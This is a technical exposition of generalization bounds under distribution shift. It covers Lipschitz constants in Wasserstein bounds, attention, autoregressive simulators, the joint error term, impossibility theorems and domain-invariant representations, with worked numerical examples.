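The Wasserstein bounds multiply the distance between the two hospitals' data distributions by a Lipschitz constant. The examples so far assumed a value for this constant, such as 5 percentage points of expected loss per unit of brightness, but a team with a real model has to justify the value it uses. If the true constant is larger, the inequality may be false, and the team may be unable to detect this from the source data.

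What has to be Lipschitz is the expected loss g(x), and for absolute error its constant is at most the model's plus that of the true relation, as shown above. Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, prove a bound with the same sum for a true function f and a model h, where g(x) = |h(x) − f(x)|:

E_T|h − f| ≤ E_S|h − f| + (Lip(h) + Lip(f)) · W1(S_X, T_X)

The sum can be much too large. For example, if h equals f, then g is zero everywhere, however steep h and f are. But a team that does not know f outside its data does not know g there either, so it usually has to bound the steepness of h and f separately.

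### A line fitted to a parabola

Let the truth be f(x) = x², with source inputs uniform on [0, 1]. The covariance of x and x² is 1/12, the same as the variance of x, so the least-squares line has slope 1. It passes through the means, 1/2 and 1/3, which gives h(x) = x − 1/6. Its absolute error is

g(x) = |x² − x + 1/6|

and the average over the source is about 0.064.

If the target is uniform on [2, 3], the average error there is 19/3 − 5/2 + 1/6 = 4.0. Every input moves by 2, so W1 = 2. The slope of the error, |2x − 1|, never exceeds 1 on the source interval [0, 1], so someone who has seen only the source would calculate a "bound" of 0.064 + 1 · 2 = 2.06. The actual error is almost twice that. On [0, 3] the slope reaches 5, and the valid bound is 0.064 + 5 · 2 = 10.06.

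| Source of the constant | Constant | Limit on target error | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on [0, 1] | 1 | 2.06 | No |
| Truth plus line on [0, 1] | 2 + 1 | 6.06 | No |
| Error on [0, 3] | 5 | 10.06 | Yes |
| Truth plus line on [0, 3] | 6 + 1 | 14.06 | Yes |

The 6.06 in the second row exceeds the actual error only by luck. For a target uniform on [5, 6], the same constant gives 0.064 + 3 · 5 = 15.06, but the average error is 25.0. The valid limits are loose because they apply the steepest slope to the whole distance, while the average error rises by 3.94 over a distance of 2, or about 2 per unit.

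Checking the slopes at source and target inputs is still not enough. Suppose the error is 0 on [0, 1], 1 on [2, 3], and rises in a straight line between them. Its slope is zero at every input that either distribution can produce, yet the error goes from 0 to 1. Slopes are enough when they are known throughout a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), states that the Lipschitz constant on such a region equals the largest gradient norm. The smallest convex region containing [0, 1] and [2, 3] is [0, 3], so the team also has to know the slope between 1 and 2, where it has no data from either distribution.

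Squared error makes the problem worse because its slope grows with the error. Guerra and colleagues prove a version of the bound for squared error that uses W2, the root-mean-square counterpart of W1, and a constant that also contains the second moments of both distributions. For the parabola, with the slopes from [0, 3], this version limits the mean squared error on the target to about 506, while the actual value is 17.3.

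### Zero-one loss has no constant

The assumption fails for the zero-one loss. Suppose a classifier predicts "pneumonia" when a number x, computed from the image, exceeds 0.5. All patients at both hospitals are healthy, with x = 0.49 for every image at A and x = 0.51 for every image at B. Shifting every x by 0.02 raises the error from 0 to 1, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 50. With x = 0.499 and x = 0.501, the constant must be at least 500, and no finite constant covers every such pair. The labelling rule is the same at both hospitals, so the jump comes from the loss.

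The usual repair is a loss that falls gradually. Let the classifier produce a score s(x) whose sign is its answer, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The margin y · s(x) is positive when the answer is right, and it is larger the further the score is from changing sign. The margin loss of width γ is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of γ or more, and 1 − y · s(x)/γ in between. It is never below the zero-one loss, and its slope in the score is at most 1/γ. If the label is the same at both ends of every move in the transport plan, then

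error rate on T ≤ margin loss on S + (Lip(s)/γ) · W1(S_X, T_X)

Suppose s is an image's distance from the decision boundary, and A's images are all on the correct side, with s spread evenly between 0 and 1. A share γ of them lies within γ of the boundary and has an average loss of 1/2, so the margin loss on A is γ/2. If B's images are all 0.02 closer to the boundary, 2% of them cross it, so the error on B is 2%. The bound on this error is γ/2 + 0.02/γ, which is 101% for γ = 0.02, 20% for γ = 0.2 and 52% for γ = 1.

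The bound is smallest at γ = 0.2, where it is still ten times the actual error. A larger γ counts more correct answers as partial errors, while a smaller one increases the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Multiplying every score by ten does not tighten the bound, because it multiplies both Lip(s) and the margins by ten. A team that chooses γ after looking at its sample also needs a slightly larger sampling term.

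### Upper and lower limits for a network

To use this bound, the team needs Lip(s) for its network. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer with matrix W, in Euclidean distance, is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The common ReLU activation, max(0, x), has constant 1. By the composition rule, the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on the whole network's constant.

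The product of the layers' norms can be far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100. But together the two layers return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The product is too high because it doesn't account for the second layer shrinking the direction that the first one stretches. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is 10²⁰, while the true constant is still 1.

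Errors in the activations' Lipschitz constants multiply in the same way. Luo and colleagues show that the constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid activation and 1/2 for the softmax function, while earlier papers had given 1 for both. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, the correction lowers the upper limit by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million.

The largest gradient norm found at the data points is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because no gradient norm of a differentiable function can exceed that constant. Gradient ascent can search for steeper inputs. Luo and colleagues use such a search to check their constants for activation functions, but for a deep network it may stop at an input that is not the steepest. Suppose the product of norms gives an upper bound of 10,000 and the largest gradient norm found is 5. With W1 = 0.01, the mismatch term is between 5% and 10,000%, and only 10,000%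 is certain to be a valid bound.

Sampling also gives only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. In one experiment, Guerra and colleagues drew 250 realizations of input pairs from 11 candidate distributions and took the largest ratio of output distance to input distance as the constant, both for the true map and for the trained network. This ratio is useful for comparing training distributions, but it cannot certify an error bound because the true constant may be larger.

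Another approach is to build the network so that its constant is known. An orthogonal matrix preserves all distances, so a network made of orthogonal layers and ReLU activations has a constant of at most 1, and the scores of two images cannot differ by more than the distance between the images. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. One is the Cayley transform, which turns any matrix B with Bᵀ = −B into the orthogonal matrix (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹, so training can adjust B freely. Orthogonal layers make Lip(s) small, but they also restrict the margins, and the bound depends on the ratio Lip(s)/γ.

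*Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty instead. A transformer sets the rate at which a hidden state changes, and training penalizes the square of that rate. The paper proves that, for an optimally trained model, the outputs for two examples differ by at most C times the distance between the inputs plus C′ times the distance between the labels. A stronger penalty makes both constants smaller, and without the penalty they become unbounded. The proof concerns an ideal optimum over a class of functions, so it does not give C for a network trained by gradient descent. On a large collection of web text, the penalized version of GPT-2 reached a test loss of 3.03, against 3.21 for the original. Regularity therefore need not reduce accuracy, though this comparison does not test the Wasserstein bound.

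### Attention

The composition rule fails for an ordinary transformer on unrestricted inputs because one of its components, self-attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Self-attention replaces each token, a vector that represents a piece of the input, with a weighted average of all tokens, where the weights depend on the dot products between them. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz on the whole input space under any p-norm.

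An example with numbers as tokens shows why. Let the weight of x_j in the new value of token i be proportional to exp(x_i · x_j). At x_i = 0, all N weights are equal, and the derivative of the new value with respect to x_i is the variance of the tokens plus 1/N. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, this is 200/3 + 1/3 = 67. For 0, 100 and −100, it is 6,667. The derivative can be made arbitrarily large by spreading the tokens further apart.

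Attention is Lipschitz when the tokens stay within a ball of fixed radius. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the Lipschitz constant then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the sequence length, and that in the worst case it grows at least that fast over a certain range of lengths. The local constant is much smaller for some long inputs, and it is 1 for a sequence that repeats a single token. The local bounds collected in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also grow with the sequence length and the size of the input. A Wasserstein bound for a transformer therefore has to specify a maximum token size and a maximum sequence length, and the target inputs must stay within both limits too.

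Most transformers normalize tokens before attention, which limits their size. But normalization divides by the standard deviation of a token's coordinates, so it is very steep for tokens whose coordinates are nearly equal. Implementations usually add a small number to the variance, often 10⁻⁵, which keeps the slope below about 316. The product of the slopes over 48 normalizations is then finite, but it can be as large as 10¹²⁰.

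### Which inputs count as close

The team also chooses how to measure the distance between two inputs, and Euclidean distance between pixels can be a poor choice. Take X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 moves an image by 0.05 · 224 = 11.2 in Euclidean distance. Changing the brightness of a 10 × 10 patch by 0.3, which could be a faint sign of pneumonia, moves it by only 3.

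If that shadow raises the probability of pneumonia, p(x), from almost 0 to almost 1, then p has a Lipschitz constant of about 1/3 or more. Suppose B's scanner makes every image brighter by 0.05 and changes nothing else. W1 is then 11.2, so a bound that includes p's Lipschitz constant has a mismatch term of at least about 11.2/3, or 373%. The bound is therefore vacuous, even for a classifier that ignores brightness.

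W1 also grows with the number of coordinates d, as in the example with forty shifts. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, find the same √d growth for a cube that gets slightly larger in every direction, and they conclude that such bounds are meaningful only for small shifts. This is right if the Lipschitz constant stays the same as d grows, but for some functions the constant shrinks. The average brightness of an image has a Euclidean constant of 1/√d, which cancels the growth in the distance. A function of a single pixel can have a constant of 1 for any d, so its bound still grows as √d.

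The team could instead measure distances between embeddings, which are vectors that a trained network computes from the images. An embedding that discards brightness would solve the problem with B's scanner, but it might also discard the shadow. Suppose it gives healthy and sick patients the same vectors, and that 5% of patients at A and 20% at B have pneumonia. Then the two distributions of embeddings are identical, so W1 is zero, but a program that always answers "no pneumonia" is wrong for 5% of patients at A and 20% at B. If the shadow determines the diagnosis, covariate shift holds for the images but not for the embeddings, because the probability of pneumonia given the embedding differs between the hospitals. Texts have similar problems, since "evidence of pneumonia" and "no evidence of pneumonia" differ by only one word but have opposite meanings.

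### Models that predict from their own predictions

Lipschitz constants matter even more when a model receives its own outputs as inputs. A learned simulator predicts a physical system's next state, then uses that prediction to compute the one after. Because the simulator was trained on true states, its predictions come from a different distribution than its training inputs, and the difference grows with each step.

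Let F be the true step, G the learned one with Lipschitz constant L, and ε a limit on the one-step error ‖G(x) − F(x)‖. Write x_n for the true state after n steps, x̂_n for the predicted one and e_n for the distance between them, with e₀ = 0. Adding and subtracting G(x_n) gives

e_{n+1} ≤ ‖G(x̂_n) − G(x_n)‖ + ‖G(x_n) − F(x_n)‖ ≤ L · e_n + ε

So e₁ ≤ ε, e₂ ≤ ε(1 + L), e₃ ≤ ε(1 + L + L²), and in general

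e_n ≤ ε · (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1 the sum is nε, and for L < 1 it never exceeds ε/(1 − L). If the true and simulated trajectories start from the same state, pairing their states gives a transport plan, so the sum also bounds the Wasserstein distance between true and predicted states.

| L | 12 steps, ε = 0.3% | 30 steps, ε = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| 1.15 | 8.7% | 130% |

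When L is above 1, reducing the one-step error ε helps only a little. For L = 1.15, if ε is halved, the bound takes about five more steps to reach any given limit.

In *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System*, Etienam, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive this bound and apply it to an oil and gas field off Norway. Their simulator predicts pressure and the shares of water, oil and gas in 113,344 cells, over 30 steps covering 3,298 days. They trained one version on single steps from true states. They trained another on its own successive predictions, with an added penalty for violating the flow equations. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than predicting the average over all simulated cases.

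For gas, the R² of the single-step version fell to about 0.38 near day 1,250, while the other version stayed above 0.90 throughout. For oil, the single-step version had an R² of about 0.96 and the other was above 0.99. For pressure, the R² of the single-step version dipped to about 0.72 and later recovered, and from about day 2,100 both versions were near 0.80. The differences for water were small. Training on its own predictions, the physics penalty, or both helped where errors grew fastest, but the comparison changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

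The study presents the collapse for gas as quantitative confirmation of the bound, with L ≈ 1.15 and ε ≈ 0.003, but the evidence is weak. It estimates L from the same decline in R² that it then uses L to explain. With those values, the formula gives 0.087 after 12 steps, not the 0.12 that the paper reports, and the observed R² implies a relative error of about 0.79 by the paper's own estimate. If that estimate is right, the error was nine times the supposed upper limit, so L or ε must be too small. With ε = 0.003, L would have to be about 1.5.

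Etienam and colleagues also argue that a strong enough physics penalty pushes L below 1 and so stops the growth. The penalty keeps violations of the equations small on average, but a function that is small on average can still be steep, so the conclusion needs more smoothness than the penalty provides. Where the real system amplifies small differences, as it can near a moving gas front, an accurate simulator has to amplify them too, so its L cannot be below 1.

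In chaotic systems this amplification is unavoidable. In work on turbulent flows, Chakraborty, Kim and Maulik (2026) argue in *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* that any simulator that predicts a single outcome makes a distributional error at every step that training cannot remove, and that these errors accumulate exponentially. They instead train a diffusion model, which generates random samples of the next state, so that better training can reduce the one-step error in distribution. They also train it over several steps at a time and report much more stable long simulations than with single-step training. Generating samples addresses the recursion's ε, but small errors can still grow.

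### Choosing training data with the bound

A team that can decide where to collect its data can use the bound to choose the training distribution that makes the right-hand side smallest. Guerra and colleagues do this for a family of target distributions. Their algorithm alternates between training a model on the current distribution and moving that distribution to reduce the model's squared error plus a penalty based on the distribution's W2 distance to the targets. It needs a source of correct labels for any input, such as a computationally intensive numerical solver, and an assumed upper limit on the model's Lipschitz constant. If both steps minimize exactly, the combined objective never increases from one round to the next.

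They tested this on two problems from physics. In one, a network predicts how a fluid flows through a porous material from the material's conductivity. The algorithm adjusted a single parameter, the average log-conductivity of the training examples, for 20 target distributions. Over 13 runs, the average relative error on the targets fell to about 4%. In the other, a network predicts boundary voltages from boundary currents, and the error also fell within ten rounds. The constants in that experiment were the sampled lower limits described above, so the quantity the algorithm minimized was not a certified bound, though the results support using it as a guide for collecting data.

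The paper's largest improvements come from a different algorithm, which does not use the bound. For kernel regression, it minimizes the target error directly by gradient descent on the training distribution. On a standard test function with five inputs, the relative error fell from 0.754 to 0.144. The advantage is smaller after counting the extra labels needed to find the better distribution.

A third experiment shows the limits of using distance alone. The task is to reconstruct the conductivity inside an object from voltages applied at its edge and the resulting currents. Guerra and colleagues trained four networks, each on voltage patterns from a narrow band of frequencies, and tested all four on frequencies from 0.5π to 7π. The W1 column gives the distance between the training and test frequencies, calculated from their intervals.

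| Training frequencies | W1 in frequency | Error in training band | Error on full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5π to π | 3π | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| 3.5π to 4π | 1.5π | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| 5π to 5.5π | 1.9π | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 6.5π to 7π | 3π | 1.7% | 13.2% |

The lowest and highest bands are equally far from the test distribution, but the network trained on the lowest band has six times the error of the one trained on the highest. The network trained on the closest band also did slightly worse than the one trained on its neighbour. These results don't contradict the theorem, which uses the distance between voltage patterns and a separate Lipschitz constant for each network. But someone choosing training data by distance in frequency would have had no reason to prefer the highest band to the lowest.

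### Assuming more than a limited slope

The line did badly on [2, 3] because the true function is quadratic. Someone who knew this could have recovered the function from three exact measurements in [0, 1] and made no error on the target. A Lipschitz constant limits only the function's slope, so it does not include this information.

Adcock and colleagues prove bounds of this stronger kind for holomorphic functions, which are differentiable in the complex numbers and therefore very smooth. The training inputs are uniform on a box where every coordinate runs from −1 to 1, and the test inputs can have any distribution on a larger box from −ω to ω. A list of numbers b₁, b₂, … describes how rough the function is in each coordinate, and κ is the total roughness that the theorem can tolerate. The b_i must decrease fast enough and satisfy

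(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · (b₁ + b₂ + …) < κ,  where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

for some p between 0 and 1. Then, with high probability and without noise, a least-squares fit of suitable polynomials to m examples has an error of order (m/log⁴m)^(1 − 1/p) everywhere on the larger box. For p = 1/2 this falls roughly like 1/m. With the Lipschitz bound, the mismatch term L · W1 remains however many source examples the team collects.

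The requirement tightens quickly with distance. For p = 1/2, the factor in front of the sum is 2.8 when the box grows by 10% and 51 when it doubles, so the sum of the b_i must be about 18 times smaller when the box doubles. Their experiments are consistent with the theory. They trained one network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and another on the equations of fluid flow. In both cases, the error on distant test distributions kept falling as they added training data, even where W2 was large, though it fell more slowly than the error on the training distribution.

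The theorem for neural networks covers a specially constructed family, so these experiments do not show that an ordinary trained network meets the theorem's conditions. The assumption about the true function also extends beyond the training region, as a Lipschitz constant on [0, 3] does, so the training data cannot confirm it. Mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many differential equations depend on the parameters in this smooth way, but nobody has a comparable theorem about how a radiologist's diagnosis depends on the pixels of an X-ray.

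## Accounting for labels that change or cannot be seen

A team cannot tell from images alone how a second hospital's radiologists would read them. This limits every bound the team computes from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, whichever distance between distributions it uses.

Suppose two hospitals, B and B′, would send exactly the same images, but wherever the correct label at B is "pneumonia", the correct label at B′ is "no pneumonia", and vice versa. A classifier h gives one verdict per image, so it errs on each image at exactly one of the two hospitals, and

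R_B(h) + R_B′(h) = 1

The team has the same data in both cases, so it computes the same limit u for both. If u is below 50%, it is false for B or B′, because their error rates sum to 100% and cannot both be below 50%. A bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ at each hospital is therefore below 50% with probability at most 2δ.

Any useful bound therefore needs an assumption that excludes B or B′. Suppose the team assumes only that B's radiologists depart from A's standards on at most 5% of B's images. The classifier might otherwise have got all of those images right, so its error could rise by the full 5 points. Only a stronger assumption, not a better proof, could shrink this label term.

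### The joint error

The usual assumption is that the joint error λ is small. The bound that introduced λ earlier used the HΔH-divergence only to limit how much more h and h*, the model that attains λ, disagree at B than at A. Any other limit M on that difference works equally well if the loss satisfies the triangle inequality, so in general

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + M + λ

For a Wasserstein version, let every model in the class be K-Lipschitz with outputs between 0 and 1, and let the loss be the absolute error. Between two images x and x′, the disagreement |h − h*| changes by at most

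|h(x) − h(x′)| + |h*(x) − h*(x′)| ≤ 2K · dist(x, x′)

so it is 2K-Lipschitz, and

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 2K · W1(S_X, T_X) + λ

Unlike the Wasserstein bounds of the previous section, this bound needs no Lipschitz constant for the true relation between images and labels. But if the true labels change faster than a K-Lipschitz model's output can, λ is large. In the two-scanner example, readings are even at A and odd at B, and pneumonia is present exactly when the reading is odd. A model's average output at B can exceed its average at A by at most K, so for K up to 1, the smallest joint error λ is 1 − K. The bound is then R_S(h) + 2K + (1 − K), which is at least 100%. For larger K, λ is zero but the mismatch term alone exceeds 200%, so the bound is vacuous for every K. In their survey, Redko and colleagues mark the bounds that contain a term nobody can estimate, including all four that use a Wasserstein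 distance.

### What a small λ excludes

λ contains the target error of h*, which nobody can compute without labels from B. The source labels give only a lower limit. If every model in the class errs on at least 6% of A's images, λ is at least 6%. The team can therefore discover that it assumed too small a λ, but not that it assumed a large enough one. The framework by Acuna and co-authors replaced λ with its value on the samples, which Wang and Mao consider no clear advantage because the sample version also needs target labels.

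The two opposite hospitals show what the assumption accomplishes. Let λ and λ′ be the joint errors of A with B and of A with B′, and let h₁ and h₂ be the models that attain them. On the target images, h₁ and h₂ disagree at least 1 − R_B(h₁) − R_B′(h₂) of the time, because they approximate opposite labels. On A's images they disagree at most R_S(h₁) + R_S(h₂) of the time. The difference between these two rates is at most half the HΔH-divergence, so

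λ + λ′ + ½ d_HΔH ≥ 1

If the mismatch term is 10%, λ and λ′ sum to at least 90%, so assuming a joint error of at most 5% rules out at least one of the two hospitals. If the class is so flexible that the mismatch term is 100%, both joint errors can be zero, in which case the assumption rules out neither.

A small λ means that a single model in the class, with the same weights, would do well at both hospitals. λ therefore depends both on how the radiologists label images and on which models the class contains. Because λ adds the error rates at the two hospitals, errors that no model can avoid count twice. If even the best classifier errs on 4% of images at each hospital, λ is at least 8%.

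### Comparing the two labelling functions

Other bounds try to remove the model class from the label term. Let f_S(x) and f_T(x) be the readings that A's and B's radiologists would give image x. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replace λ with the smaller of two disagreement rates:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

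This form applies to yes-or-no classifiers. The two rates are cross-domain errors, which measure how often A's and B's radiologists would disagree, first on A's images and then on B's. Both rates are zero under covariate shift.

The paper states this theorem for any model class, but it does not hold for all of them. One counterexample uses the two scanners, with the odd-even rule at both hospitals and thresholds as the models. The label term is zero because the rule is the same, and the mismatch term is 2%. The classifier that always answers "no pneumonia" makes no errors at A, so the inequality limits its error at B to 2%, but it misclassifies every image there.

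The proof treats the error of h at B as a disagreement between two models in the class, but one of them, f_T, may not be in the class. Wang and Mao adapt the same label term to their own divergence and state the missing condition, that the labelling functions must be in the class or close to it. Suppose the nearest model in the class differs from f_T on a share a_S of A's images and a share a_T of B's. The version with E_S then holds after adding a_S + a_T. This sum is again an approximation term for two distributions at once, so the bound still depends on the model class.

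Total variation needs no such condition because its set F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, so the label term in the slides of *Lecture 2* is just the disagreement between the labelling functions. For the two scanners it gives 100%, which is correct but vacuous.

The team can measure the first cross-domain error without any images from B by sending 500 randomly chosen X-rays from A to B's radiologists. If they contradict A's readings on 25, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true disagreement rate to 5% + 5.5% = 10.5% with 95% confidence. If B can share its images, though, it would be better for them to read 500 of those instead, because those readings would measure the classifier's error at B directly.

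### Two impossibility theorems

Perhaps a better algorithm could manage with weaker assumptions, for instance by using B's images to choose the model. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, rule this out for two pairs of assumptions. The algorithm receives any number of labelled source examples and any number of unlabelled target inputs. Neither of these pairs is enough to guarantee success:

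- covariate shift and a small λ
- covariate shift and a small HΔH-divergence

No matter how small we require λ or the divergence to be, there are source data and target inputs on which every algorithm can fail. For any algorithm and any pair of sample sizes, some labelling of the target inputs satisfies the assumptions but gives the algorithm an error of at least 50% for at least half of all samples drawn.

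The proof for the second pair uses the two-scanner construction. Suppose all of A's images have even readings and are healthy. All of B's images have odd readings, and two rules are possible there. Under g every image shows pneumonia, and under g′ none does.

1. A never produces an odd reading, so both rules are compatible with everything at A, and covariate shift holds under either.
2. The mismatch term for thresholds is 2% under either rule, and a scanner with more distinct readings makes it smaller.
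3. The algorithm's data have the same distribution under both rules. Whatever classifier it returns, the errors under g and g′ sum to 1.
4. Every sample therefore leads to an error of at least 50% under g or under g′. One of the two rules must have this effect in at least half of all samples, and that rule defeats the algorithm.

The joint error is 98% under g and 0 under g′, so a small λ would have excluded g.

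For the other pair, λ has to be small under both rules, which requires a large divergence. Let A's readings be uniform from 0 to 1 and B's uniform from 0.99 to 1. A's labels are 0 for readings between 0.97 and 0.99 and 1 for all others. Each model predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. If B's labels are all 0, a threshold of 0.97 gives no errors on B and 1% on A, so λ is 1%. If B's labels are all 1, always predicting 1 gives no errors on B and 2% on A, so λ is 2%. To make both cases compatible with covariate shift, the proof splits the readings above 0.99 into odd and even points, as with the scanners, so that A produces only the odd ones and B only the even ones.

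Ben-David and colleagues use the same example, without the separation into odd and even points, to warn against reweighting. Ordinary training gives a threshold of 0.97, which predicts 0 for all of B's readings. Training on examples reweighted to resemble B gives a prediction of 1 for those readings, because A's labels above 0.99 are 1. Reweighting therefore lowers the error from 100% to 0 if B's labels are also 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are 0. The covariate shift assumption fails in the second case, but the team's data would look the same in both.

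The paper concludes that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant", because a small divergence and a small λ are sufficient without it and it cannot replace either of them. This is true when the two domains may have no inputs in common. When their inputs overlap, covariate shift matters because it makes importance weighting valid.

Even then, the team needs images that recur or labels that vary smoothly between similar images. Suppose both hospitals draw from the same billion equally likely images. Two samples of 6,000 share 0.036 images on average, so A's labels give almost no information about B's images unless similar images have similar labels. Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions.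 In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the number of source labels needed stays at its usual level. Unlabelled images from B can therefore provably help, but they cannot replace an assumption about the labels.

### A map that reverses the labels

Since a team can estimate the mismatch term but not λ, many algorithms are designed to reduce the mismatch. They train a network to turn each image into an embedding, so that a classifier on the embeddings makes few errors at A and the embeddings from A and B have nearly the same distribution. For example, a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second network to tell the two hospitals' embeddings apart, while the first network is trained to prevent this. The joint-error bound still applies to the embeddings, but with a new λ.

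Zhao and colleagues give an example of what can happen to that λ. Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0) and labeled 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2) and labeled 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere makes no errors in either domain, so λ is zero for models that output 1 on a single interval.

Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both distributions uniform on (0, 1), so every distance between them is zero. But the source label is 1 for mapped inputs above 1/2, while the target label is 1 for those below 1/2. Any classifier of the mapped inputs is therefore wrong at each point in exactly one domain, so its source and target errors sum to 1.

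| | Before the map | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest source error | 0% | 0% |
| Mismatch term | 100% | 0% |
| λ | 0% | 100% |
| Bound | 100% | 100% |

The bound is the same in both columns because the map only moves the 100% from a term the team can estimate to λ, which it cannot estimate. A team that ignored λ would report an error limit of 0% for a classifier that gets every target input wrong.

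A different map, x + 1 on the source and 2 − x on the target, aligns the two distributions equally well and also makes the labels agree. A classifier with no source errors then has no target errors. The source labels and unlabelled target inputs give no reason to prefer this map to the other.

Zhao and colleagues also use the unmapped example to argue that their label term can be smaller than λ, but the example does not show this. Their label term is 1/2 there, and they give λ = 1 for models that answer 0 on one interval and 1 elsewhere. One such model, which answers 0 only between −1 and −1/2, makes no source errors and is wrong on half the target, so λ is at most 1/2.

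*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which the representation keeps one of two features. The label is 1 when the second feature is positive. The features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each feature alone has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly. A classifier that uses the second feature makes no target errors, while one that uses the first gets every target label wrong. This seems closer to what could go wrong in a hospital, where the first feature might be a mark that technicians put on the images of sick patients at hospital A and of healthy patients at hospital B.

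### When the label frequencies differ

In these examples, a better map would have solved the problem. If the share of positive labels differs between the domains, perfect alignment always causes errors. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound for any classifier that works on embeddings:

R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½ · [ d_JS(labels) − d_JS(embeddings) ]²

It holds when the first distance is at least as large as the second. d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. The paper takes this divergence to lie between 0 and 1, which implies base-2 logarithms.

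Suppose 50% of source labels and 90% of target labels are positive, and the embeddings are perfectly aligned. With H(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no label that is positive with probability p, the divergence between the labels is

H(0.7) − ½ · [H(0.5) + H(0.9)] = 0.881 − 0.734 = 0.147

so the two errors sum to at least 0.147/2, or about 0.07. Natural logarithms would give 0.05.

A step inside the paper's own proof gives a much larger limit. With perfect alignment, the classifier answers "positive" equally often in both domains, say with frequency q. Its source error is at least |q − 0.5| and its target error at least |q − 0.9|, so the two sum to at least 0.4. If the alignment is imperfect, the two frequencies can differ by at most the total variation between the embeddings, and

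R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ |difference in label frequencies| − TV(embeddings)

If 5% of patients at A and 20% at B have pneumonia, the error rates at the two hospitals sum to at least 15% under perfect alignment. A classifier that mislabels 4% of images at A therefore mislabels at least 11% at B, however the team trains it. This holds even if each hospital has its own map. But equal label frequencies do not guarantee a good result, since both limits are zero for the map that reversed the labels.

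In 2019, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In the four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose for the first ten or so iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept improving. They saw the same pattern on data sets they had deliberately unbalanced. The decline fits the theorem, but the lower bound applies to the sum of the source and target errors and does not predict when target accuracy will peak.

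### Information lost in the representation

The λ for a fixed representation is never smaller than the λ for the original inputs because, as Johansson and colleagues point out, the models that use the representation are a subset of all the models available. This restriction can lower the HΔH-divergence and can raise λ, so an algorithm that reduces only the observable terms may increase the whole bound.

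Covariate shift can also hold for the images and fail for the embeddings, as it did for the embedding that discarded the shadow. Johansson and colleagues give this effect its own term, η. Write L_S(z) and L_T(z) for the average loss at embedding z in the source and in the target. Then

η = E_T[ L_T(z) − L_S(z) ]

It is zero if every image has its own embedding, or if the lost information matters equally at both hospitals. Otherwise, measuring it requires labels from B.

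Their bound treats the rest of the shift differently from the bounds above. Where the source density S(z) is at least some chosen ε, it uses importance weighting. Elsewhere it gives source examples a weight of 1 and adds the target's excess probability. With w_ε for these weights and a loss between 0 and 1,

R_T(h) ≤ E_S[ w_ε(z) · loss ] + Σ max(T(z) − S(z), 0) + η

where the sum covers only embeddings with S(z) < ε, and is an integral for continuous embeddings.

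Suppose the embeddings distinguish only three age groups, and ε is 5%.

| Patients | Share at A | Share at B | Error at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 40% | 2% |
| 65 to 90 | 19% | 50% | 12% |
| Over 90 | 1% | 10% | 12% |

The weighted error is 0.40 · 2% + 0.50 · 12% + 0.01 · 12% = 6.9%. Only the oldest group is too rare at A, and it adds 10% − 1% = 9 points. Johansson and colleagues' bound is therefore 15.9% plus η. The total variation between the hospitals is 40%, so the bound that adds it to A's error of 4% is 44% plus the same η. Johansson and colleagues' bound is smaller because it adds nothing for differences in frequency that A's data can correct.

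An invertible representation would make η zero, but it cannot create overlap where the original images had none. As a compromise, the paper suggests training the network so that another network can approximately reconstruct the image from its embedding. Its claim that this keeps η small is a conjecture that depends on smoothness.

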